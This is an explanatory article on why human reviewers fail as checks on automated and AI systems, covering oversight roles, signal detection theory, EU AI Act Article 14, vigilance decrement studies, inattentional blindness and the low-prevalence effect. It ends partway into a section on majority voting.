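# The limits of human judgment as a check on automated systems

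## What is asked of a person who checks a machine?

Human oversight means assigning people to watch an automated system so that they can catch its errors and prevent or undo the damage. Psychologists and engineers have studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and lawmakers now require it for artificial intelligence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to give somebody the job and train them for it, and a colleague who happens to notice a strange result does not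 count as a safeguard.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list the hopes behind human oversight, including that people may weigh ethical considerations and social norms, and judge unusual cases, better than a machine does. They also report an irony critics have pointed out, that organisations often buy an automated system because they expect it to outdo human experts and then ask those same experts to catch its mistakes.

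Whether people can check a machine depends a good deal on which job they have. A reviewer, a person who judges whether a machine's output or action is acceptable, may watch a system while it runs or approve its outputs one at a time. People also supply the answers that developers use to train and score machines. These jobs differ in the information, time, competence and power they require.

### Monitoring, approving and supplying reference answers

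A driver whose car steers itself along a motorway is monitoring it. The car acts continuously, nobody asks the driver to decide anything, and for most of the trip the right thing to do is nothing. The driver needs a live view of the road and of what the car is doing, the skill to take over, working controls, and enough time to act between the first sign of trouble and the harm. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses the case. It is a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions. In the EDPS's view, human judgment can rescue such a situation only if the operator has time to react and an interface that supports quick intervention. The EDPS also warns against assuming that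 a system will hand over control when it meets something unusual. Many systems cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities, and some have no way to pass a case to a human, so the driver has to notice without a warning when to take over.

Finding a machine's error takes several steps, and each can go wrong separately. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring down into the availability, detection and interpretation of cues. A cue is an observable feature from which a person infers something they cannot observe directly. A warning sign may arrive too late or sit in a log that the reviewer never opens. It may appear on the screen but go unnoticed among other signals. Or the reviewer may see it and misjudge what it means.

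Approval works differently, because the machine's output takes effect only after a person accepts it. Examples are a teacher signing off the marks a program has given to a pile of exams, or a clerk releasing a payment that software has prepared. The teacher needs the students' answers and the marking scheme, knowledge of the subject, the right to change a mark, and enough time to read each paper. Time often runs short. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, using a printed sample solution. Anyone who read all 82 answers had under 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about spending the time selectively, for instance on borderline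 cases or on the kinds of answer to which the AI tended to award undeserved points. The researchers chose the time limit for a design workshop, so it doesn't show how much time people get in practice.

A person who checks a system also needs the authority to change or overrule it. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The European Data Protection Supervisor treats the episode as oversight in name only. Even with formal authority, an operator may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be correct.

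A reference answer is a human judgment that developers treat as correct when they train or score a machine. Anyone who has moved an email to the junk folder may have supplied one. The person supplying it needs to see the full message, have a clear idea of what counts as junk, and know enough to apply it; for a tumour on a scan, that means medical training. They usually have time to think, and they don't need a stop button, because nothing is running. Their judgment takes effect later and more widely. A teacher who wrongly approves one mark harms one student, whereas a mistake in an answer key can affect every output of a machine trained on it, and can cause a machine's correct answers to be marked wrong.

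One hospital may need all three kinds of checking. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist overrides the tool's report when it is wrong about a patient, while a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance across many patients. If the developer later retrains the tool on the radiologist's corrected reports, those reports also serve as reference answers.

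For the people who watch and approve, Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions of effectiveness:

- *Causal power.* The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot may need a stop button; for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
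- *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control.* The person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job that may be so dull that any normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risk.

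They argue that the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility. An organisation that withholds one of them but keeps the reviewer's name on the form has therefore arranged for someone to be blamed for harm they could not prevent. The conditions are conceptual, however, and while they specify what an organisation should provide, they don't establish how often a willing, informed and empowered reviewer will get the answer right.

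### Validity and reliability

Whether a person's judgments can serve as a standard depends on their validity and reliability. Validity is how closely the judgments match the truth. Reliability is how closely repeated judgments of the same case agree, whether or not they are right.

Suppose an exam answer deserves 6 points out of 10, and two examiners each mark it on three separate days without remembering their earlier marks. Examiner A gives it 8, 8 and 8, and Examiner B gives it 3, 9 and 6. A is perfectly reliable but has a bias (an average error in one direction) of two points. B has no bias, because the marks average exactly 6, but they contain a lot of noise, or unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. B's marks are valid on average but individually unreliable. B is the better examiner for estimating how a large class has done, but an individual student could get a mark far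 below what the answer deserves, such as the 3.

Neither examiner would be a suitable standard for judging a marking program. A program that correctly gave 6 points would always look too harsh compared with A, and how it compared with B would depend on the day.

Perfect agreement does not guarantee that judgments are true, as A shows, but disagreement does limit how often single judgments can be right, because an answer with one correct mark cannot deserve both a 3 and a 9. Reliability is also easier to measure than validity. An organisation can measure reliability by giving people the same case twice, while measuring validity requires an independent way of knowing the truth, such as a later biopsy or an error that the organisation has planted itself. It is therefore tempting to report agreement as if it were accuracy.

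### Sensitivity and criterion

When a reviewer can only flag an output or let it pass, there are four possible results. Flagging an error is a hit, and passing one is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm. In the remaining case, the reviewer passes a correct output. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain an error.

The hit rate, H, is the share of errors that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Neither means much alone; a reviewer who flags everything, for example, has a hit rate of 100%.

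Signal detection theory can be used to interpret the two rates together. It applies wherever people have to decide on imperfect evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* gives examples that include detecting faint stimuli, interpreting medical tests and judging the guilt of defendants. The theory's central point is that accuracy depends both on how well a person can tell two states of the world apart and on how cautiously that person responds. Gaube and colleagues apply the theory to monitoring AI.

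Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Errors usually leave stronger impressions than correct outputs do, but not always. The strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for errors. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the strength of impression at which the reviewer starts to flag outputs, measured from the midpoint between the centres. A reviewer with a higher c needs more evidence before flagging an output, and so flags fewer of them.

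To get these quantities from the two rates, one needs a function, z, that turns a proportion into a distance. On a standard bell curve, z(p) is the number of standard deviations from the centre to the point below which a share p of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0; z(0.90) is about 1.28, and z(0.10) is about −1.28. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

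A summary sheet from the University of Birmingham gives the formula for d′, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to compute such measures for several common kinds of task. The formulas above assume that the two curves have the same width.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. Her d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56, and her c is 0. Her manager then complains that her queries delay the work, so she starts to flag outputs only when she is more certain, and c rises to 0.8. She can still distinguish errors from correct outputs as well as before, so d′ stays at 2.56. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, or about 0.48, and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, or about −2.08. These correspond to a hit rate of about 0.68 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.02, so she now misses about 32% of errors instead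 of 10%.

Here is the same change in a batch of 1,000 outputs with a prevalence of 5%:

| | c = 0 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 50 errors) | 45 | 34 |
| Misses | 5 | 16 |
| False alarms (of 950 correct outputs) | 95 | 18 |
| Correct outputs passed | 855 | 932 |
| Share of all outputs judged correctly | 90% | 97% |

The last row shows why percentage correct can be a misleading score for reviewers. The reviewer lets through three times as many errors, yet her score rises because nearly all the outputs are correct and she now wrongly flags fewer of them. A reviewer who approved the whole batch unread would score 95%. If half the outputs contained errors, the same change in criterion would lower her score from 90% to about 83%.

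The distinction also affects which remedy is likely to work. A reviewer with low sensitivity may need better information, more training or more time. A reviewer with a high criterion may already see the errors but not report them, like the operators in the EDPS briefing who fear the consequences of overruling the system. More training in spotting errors would do little for such a reviewer. A high criterion can also be appropriate, when false alarms do more harm than misses. Estimating either quantity requires knowing which outputs were errors, which raises the problem of validity again.

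### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these demands into law for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in employment, education and migration as well as safety components of certain regulated products. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

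- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too heavily, on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
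- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

An organisation that uses remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers may lift this extra requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Article 26(2) requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

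Most of Article 14 concerns knowledge and power, the first two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose. It sets no minimum hit rate or time per case. Only the clause on automation bias deals with the reviewer's own judgment, and awareness of that bias may help less than expected. A warning could lower the reviewer's criterion for objecting. Hits and false alarms would then both rise, but the reviewer would be no better at telling errors from correct outputs.

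None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them shortly before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III of the Act, which the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes as stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the Commission to limit requirements, including those on oversight, for products whose own safety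 legislation already gives equivalent protection.

If a provider lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Further units of the same unchanged model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

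## How does attention fail during long monitoring?

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay, using radar to find German submarines, which appeared as small blips. The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book about tank crews, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Psychologists now call this decline in detections over time the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review some 75 years of research on it, starting with Mackworth's 1948 paper.

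### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth designed a simple task that reproduced the monotony of watching a radar screen. A six-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps. Some observers watched for two hours, some for one, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

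Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the next hour and a half. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces detection curves from three laboratories. In one, detection falls from roughly 85% to 75%, so misses rise from about 15 to 25 in every hundred signals. In the other two, detection starts near 70% and ends slightly above 50%. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

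*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that these curves, with their steep early fall and later levelling-off, describe groups well but seldom fit a single person's record. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that the percentage of detections depended primarily on how well people detected the signal at the outset. An organisation that looks only for a decline may therefore overlook a reviewer who misses a third of the signals from the first minute.

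In Mackworth's experiments, observers who took a break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decrement. It is less clear whether encouragement helps. Klein and Feltmate report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but Shalev describes two conditions with different results. In one, observers learned beforehand that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then be on high alert and expect more signals. This briefing made no difference. In the other, observers waited for telephone instructions while they watched the clock. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall, but their detections rose sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder.

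The telephone message both interrupted and encouraged the observers, so the result can't show which of the two had the effect. A 1958 experiment by Jenkins, which Klein and Feltmate describe, suggests that the interruption mattered more. People who had a 30-second pause every five minutes showed a much smaller decline than people who watched without pauses. These results give little support for an instruction at the start of a shift as a remedy.

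### Sensitivity, criterion or looking away

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower sensitivity, d′) or may want more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion, c). In 1963, two pairs of researchers used signal detection theory to test which explanation was right and reached opposite conclusions.

Broadbent and Gregory tested people with faint sights and sounds and concluded that time on watch raised the criterion for reporting a signal but did not change sensitivity. However, detections did not fall in their study. J. Mackworth (a different Mackworth) and Taylor used a clock hand that moved smoothly and sometimes paused for an instant. They found that sensitivity (d′) fell, even in a forced-choice version of the task, in which people must choose among alternatives and so cannot withhold a report out of caution.

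In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds, asked them to judge whether each was slightly brighter than usual, and again found no drop in sensitivity (d′). They suggested that sensitivity declines only when a task demands difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had recorded a decline in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were of medium difficulty.

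The pace of the task was a better explanation. Researchers call each item the watcher has to judge an event, whether or not it is a signal, and they call the number of events per minute the event rate. In a later experiment with flashes, J. Mackworth found that sensitivity (d′) fell when non-signals came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1979 Parasuraman tested the role of memory as well. He played people either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could judge from the sound alone. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, and had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, as they would if the criterion had risen. Sensitivity declined only for the people who had to compare each sound with a remembered one at the fast rate.

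A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues contradicted this result. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992 and found that measured sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. It fell in slow tasks as well as fast ones, and in tasks that made no demand on memory.

Some of those declines may come from the way d′ is calculated. The calculation uses the false-alarm rate, and people in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms. For example, a watcher's true d′ might stay at 4 while her criterion rises from 1.2 in the first half of a session to 1.8 in the second. Her hit rate would fall from 79% to 58%, and her false-alarm rate from about 7 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 10,000. If each half contains only 500 non-signals, she will probably make no false alarms in either. The formula for d′ does not work with a rate of zero, so the researcher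 has to substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm, in each half. Her measured d′ then drops from about 3.9 to 3.3, although her ability to tell signals from non-signals has not changed.

Thomson and colleagues designed an experiment around this problem in which people watched a stream of words and responded whenever one named a four-legged creature. For one group, they replaced some of the ordinary objects with lures, creatures without four legs, which led to more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when they counted every response. The decline disappeared when they compared only the targets with the lures, though the criterion still rose. They concluded that the supposed loss of sensitivity has little basis in fact. Fraulini and colleagues objected to the paper's theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it leaves out large parts of the literature.

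In 1963, Jerison and Pickett raised a simpler possibility, that the watcher may stop looking. While she glances away, dozes or daydreams, she reports nothing. The reviewer described earlier catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If she attends to only two-thirds of the outputs and lets the rest through, her hit rate drops to 60% and her false-alarm rate to about 7%, which gives a d′ of 1.75 and a c of 0.62. She appears less sensitive and more reluctant to flag errors, although she judges the outputs she looks at exactly as before.

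Strong signals help separate these cases, because an attentive person with a high criterion will still report a very obvious signal, while someone whose mind has wandered may miss it. Researchers have therefore begun to plot detections against signal strength, early and late in a session. One such analysis found a higher criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity late in the session. Hemmerich and colleagues report that in later studies using the same method, only the criterion and the lapses robustly predicted the decrement.

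Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that a falling detection rate is not enough to establish how attention fails, and that researchers need a task that reliably produces both this decline and enough false alarms. They propose showing people a series of images, most for 800 milliseconds and about a tenth for 1,120, and asking them to respond to the longer ones. Detections in this task start to fall within about three minutes, so researchers could repeat the measurement many times in a session. So far, though, the task produces few false alarms. They suggest changing the instructions, the rewards or the share of targets to get more, but they report no data on whether this works.

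Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects and lapses can make sensitivity appear to decline when it hasn't, but they don't think this justifies dismissing the decline in every situation. They want researchers to repeat the earlier comparisons of fast and slow tasks with better methods. Present evidence best supports a rise in the criterion, and it also strongly supports lapses. A real loss of sensitivity remains plausible for fast tasks that load memory. Lapses matter most for the design of oversight, because a clearer definition of an error doesn't help a reviewer who isn't looking.

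### Why the decline happens

Resource theorists hold that monitoring is hard work because each event requires a decision, and these decisions use up limited mental resources faster than they can be restored. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which performance declined more steeply on more demanding tasks, and others in which lack of sleep worsened the decline. Fisk and Schneider's training results also fit the theory. After several hundred practice trials had made detection automatic, performance stayed level, and it declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate effort. However, the theory is often vague about what these resources are. Helton and Russell (2015), who defend it, concede that resource theorists may have invited some criticism by not saying clearly which resources monitoring uses up.

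Underload theories hold that people get bored when little happens, so their attention drifts from the screen to their own thoughts. People report more off-task thinking as a session goes on, and in some experiments they perform better when the task is more varied or when they have a second task. A compromise theory holds that people perform best when they have neither too little work nor too much. One study found that performance declined markedly at low and high mental load but not in between, although this pattern does not always replicate.

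According to the opportunity-cost account, people remain able to do the task but become less willing to. They keep weighing the value of watching against the value of doing something else, mostly without being aware of it, and as the watch continues without reward, they shift their effort elsewhere.

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) sets out predictions that could separate these explanations. If people run out of resources, performance should decline most when events come quickly. If they are bored, it should decline most when events come slowly. If they are shifting effort to where it is most useful, then with two tasks at once, one may improve while the other gets worse. In two experiments, 123 people responded to targets while following a moving object in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. The declines began at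 different times on different measures, especially when targets came quickly. Rann and Almor interpreted the results as support for elements of all three explanations, which may well be right, but the experiments did not rule any of them out.

Mackworth's telephone message offers a rougher test. If the observers had used up something that only rest could replace, a few words of encouragement should not have restored their performance at once. Rewards have a similar effect, though the improvement is brief. Both results suggest that people had unused capacity. A resource theorist can reply that the brain keeps a reserve for short bursts of effort, and some researchers have proposed that glycogen, a stored form of glucose, serves as this reserve. Nobody has yet shown that glycogen causes vigilance to rise and fall.

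Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to be enough, because several causes probably operate together, in proportions that vary by job. The right remedy depends on the cause. Slowing the flow of cases might help an overloaded reviewer but make a bored one perform worse. A rest break is the safer choice, since its benefit is consistent with all three explanations.

### Looking without seeing

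Attention can also fail in a moment, even when a person is alert and looking in the right place. They may not notice a visible but unexpected object because their attention is on something else. This is called inattentional blindness.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, showed that experts can also miss things they aren't looking for. They asked 24 radiologists to search five CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer, with up to three minutes for each scan. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it, though all 24 could see it when the researchers showed it to them afterwards. None of the 25 people without medical training who did the same search noticed the gorilla.

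Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. They spent only a few minutes on each scan, which is too short for the decline in attention that Mackworth measured. They were searching for small white spots, and the gorilla, a large dark figure, did not match what they were looking for.

The gorilla experiment undermines a common kind of evidence that somebody has checked something. A log may show that a reviewer opened a document, scrolled to the end and looked at the faulty line, but she may still not have noticed the fault. The experiment doesn't tell us how often radiologists overlook unexpected disease, because a gorilla is not a medical finding and each radiologist saw only one. The radiologists were also doing what the researchers had asked of them.

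### From clocks to machine output

Hancock, a critic of vigilance research, argues that the decline in vigilance over time is largely a product of the laboratory, where researchers make people watch something dull and inconsequential and then record that they stop watching. Hemmerich and colleagues accept the warning about artificial tasks but reply that similar declines occur elsewhere. Drivers in realistic studies of automated driving become worse at detecting critical events over time, and people who do surveillance and military monitoring show comparable declines. The wartime radar operators' failures at sea also count against Hancock's argument, since they came before the laboratory task. However, in one study of people reading mammograms for signs of cancer, sensitivity did not fall over time. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the higher stakes may explain this, but reading scans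 also differs from watching a clock in other ways.

Experimenters have mostly used clocks, flashes, tones and single words, so any conclusion about people who read a language model's answers or check its code rests on comparing the features of the tasks. One important feature is how long the signal lasts. In 1971 Broadbent concluded from the experiments up to then that detections decline for brief signals but not for signals that stay in place until somebody notices them. A driver who supervises a car's steering has to catch brief signals, as does an operator who watches alerts scroll past or watches an agent carry out its actions. A mistake in a written report stays on the page, and the reader can go back to it. Readers also usually set their own pace, which helps sustain performance. For both reasons, the classic decrement should be weaker for text and code than for live monitoring.

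Some reviews may demand more of memory than others. A reviewer who compares a summary with its source side by side has both in view, but one who checks code against a specification she read an hour ago is more like Parasuraman's listeners, who had to remember how loud the normal tone was.

Reviewers whose performance stays steady may still be checking poorly. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed signals throughout. An organisation that compares its reviewers' first hour with their fourth could find no difference and wrongly conclude that they are catching the errors.

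Mackworth's observers also knew exactly what a signal would look like, whereas people who review text or code often do not know what form the next error will take. If they have a checklist of familiar faults, they may search for those as diligently as the radiologists searched for nodules and miss a fault of another kind.

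## Why are rare errors missed more often?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when they can look at each item for as long as they want. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer of a finished report can reread it, so she doesn't have to catch brief signals as someone monitoring a live system does, but she is still prone to this effect because most of what she reads is correct.

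*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed the effect in a simulation of airport baggage screening. Volunteers with no screening experience searched for tools in pictures of overlapping, see-through objects. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), misses rose fourfold as the prevalence of targets fell from 50% to 1%. A review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), gives the lower prevalence as 2% and adds that false alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests a higher criterion (c).

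Wolfe also describes a test of radiologists at his own hospital. The radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With their consent, the researchers also inserted the same 100 cases into the hospital's ordinary screening work over many months. Cancer is rare in ordinary screening, where only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have it. The radiologists missed about 30% of the inserted cancers in ordinary work, more than double their miss rate when half the cases showed cancer. Wolfe suggests that rarity may account for perhaps half of all misses in screening. The estimate is rough because the researchers chose fairly subtle cancers and because reading for a study differs from ordinary work in other ways.

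Detection may be worse still for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Of the 78 illegal items players looked for, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 30 items only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

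### Sensitivity or criterion

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches at low prevalence (1 to 30%) and medium prevalence (40 to 60%). They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations of people's scores. The criterion (c) was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). This is a very large shift, but 1.80 is not the change in c itself, so it can't be used in the formulas for c and d′. Sensitivity (d′) was only 0.13 standard deviations lower, and the interval (−0.11 to 0.37) includes zero. On average, people could tell targets from other items about as well at low prevalence as at medium prevalence, but they were more reluctant to report them.

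Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, which can happen when studies with weak results stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think that differences between the tasks are a likelier cause, and that the effect is too large for missing studies to overturn. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data. Most of the remaining low-prevalence tests used a prevalence between 2 and 5%, so there is less evidence for prevalences below 1%, which are typical of cancer screening and baggage checks. Sensitivity also varied considerably around its average, and it may really fall in some tasks.

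Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from student novices in how far their criterion shifted, although they presumably knew far better what a tumour or a weapon looks like. This knowledge improves sensitivity, but it does not stop a person from expecting the next case to be normal.

When people learned after every search whether they had been right, the shift in the criterion was larger by about 0.97 standard deviations. Summaries at the end of a block of searches had no reliable effect, but all six estimates for them came from a single publication. Few working reviewers learn straight away whether each decision was right, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the shift in real jobs.

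### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that a searcher makes two kinds of decision, each with its own threshold. For example, a reviewer checking a long contract drafted by software picks a clause and gathers evidence about whether it is wrong. If the evidence passes her identification threshold, she flags the clause, and if not, she moves on to another. When the total time she has spent on the contract reaches her quitting threshold, she approves it.

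When errors become rare, a reviewer needs more evidence before she calls something an error (a higher identification threshold) and stops searching sooner (a lower quitting threshold). She may read a faulty clause and decide that it is probably fine, or she may stop before she gets to it.

Differences between people fit the idea of a quitting threshold. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) asked 141 students to find a letter T among 24 similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of displays. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" were much more accurate (correlation 0.79). Accuracy at 50% prevalence also predicted accuracy at 10% (correlation 0.67), so a short test with many targets could help an employer predict how well a candidate would find rare ones.

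However, forcing people to respond more slowly did not reduce their misses in an earlier experiment, so extra time helps only if people use it to search. Chen and Howe also found a task that the two-threshold account fits badly. When participants looked for blurred discs that were easy to confuse with the background, prevalence did not affect how long they searched before answering "absent".

Fleck and Mitroff offered a simpler explanation in 2007. They argued that people who have answered "absent" many times in a row press the same button out of habit, even when they have seen the target. In their experiment, the low-prevalence effect disappeared once people could correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker report that other researchers could not replicate this, and Chen and Howe conclude that habit explains misses in easy searches but not in difficult ones. An "are you sure?" button may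 therefore help reviewers correct answers they gave out of habit, but not errors they never noticed.

### When a category widens

Rarity can also lower people's criterion for flagging an item. In experiments that Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people sorted items one at a time, without feedback, into categories that shade into each other. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include items they had previously left out, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. Similarly, an editor who checks machine-written replies for rudeness might start to flag replies that are merely curt once openly rude ones become scarce.

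Feedback helps determine which effect appears. Caruso and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Lyu and colleagues in which, in this kind of task, the category widened without feedback but narrowed with it, as in the low-prevalence effect. One explanation is that people who keep answering "no" without confirmation begin to doubt their idea of the target, while people who are told each time that "no" was correct learn that targets are rare. In search tasks, withholding feedback seldom reverses the low-prevalence effect completely. When experimenters withheld it from people looking for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, the effect disappeared, but the criterion did not reliably drop below its usual level.

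Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists at Wolfe's hospital missed more cancers in their ordinary work, where they get partial feedback at best. They already knew that cancer is rare. How rare people expect errors to be probably matters more than where that expectation came from.

An organisation that uses its reviewers' flags to track a machine's error rate could overestimate or underestimate how much the machine has improved. If, as the machine improves, reviewers need stronger evidence before they flag an error, flags will fall faster than errors, and the organisation will overestimate the improvement. If reviewers start to count more things as errors, the number of flags may hold steady while serious errors disappear, and the organisation could underestimate the improvement.

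### A reasonable shift that lets errors through

A reviewer may be right to raise her criterion when errors are rare. Suppose the reviewer from the opening section, whose sensitivity (d′) is 2.56, checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong. The table shows her results with the two criteria from that section and with a third, much stricter one.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.8 | c = 1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
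| Misses (of 100 errors) | 10 | 32 | 70 |
| False alarms (of 9,900 correct outputs) | 990 | 185 | 10 |
| Misses and false alarms together | 1,000 | 217 | 80 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 8% | 27% | 75% |

When c rises from 0 to 0.8, she misses 22 more errors and raises 805 fewer false alarms. The stricter criterion therefore does less harm overall unless a miss is at least 37 times as harmful as a false alarm (805/22 ≈ 37). If each false alarm wastes ten minutes of a colleague's time, a miss would have to waste about six hours to reach that threshold. Most spelling mistakes do less harm than that, but a wrong drug dose could do much more.

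The best criterion depends on the prevalence, p, and on how many times as costly a miss is as a false alarm, k:

c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d′

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, k is 1 and the best value of c is 1.79, as in the last column. A reviewer who wanted only to be right as often as possible would therefore miss 70 of the 100 errors. The original criterion of 0 is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

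The reviewer may misjudge the consequences of her errors when she sets her criterion. She hears about false alarms quickly because colleagues complain about the delay, and with c at 0, 11 of every 12 flags would be false alarms. Misses may come to light months later, in another department, or never. Unless somebody tells her how much harm a miss does, she is likely to choose a criterion that suits the colleagues who complain.

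Prevalence also falls when the machine improves. If errors drop from 10% of outputs to 1%, and the reviewer responds by raising her criterion from 0 to 0.8, she catches 68% of errors instead of 90%. The number she misses still falls, from 100 to 32 in every 10,000 outputs, but an organisation that assumed she still caught 90% would expect her to miss only 10.

### Why a majority vote can make it worse

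Organisations often ask several people to judge the same item and accept the majority answer. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a bias that everybody shares. Rarity tends to create a shared bias, because when errors are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one.

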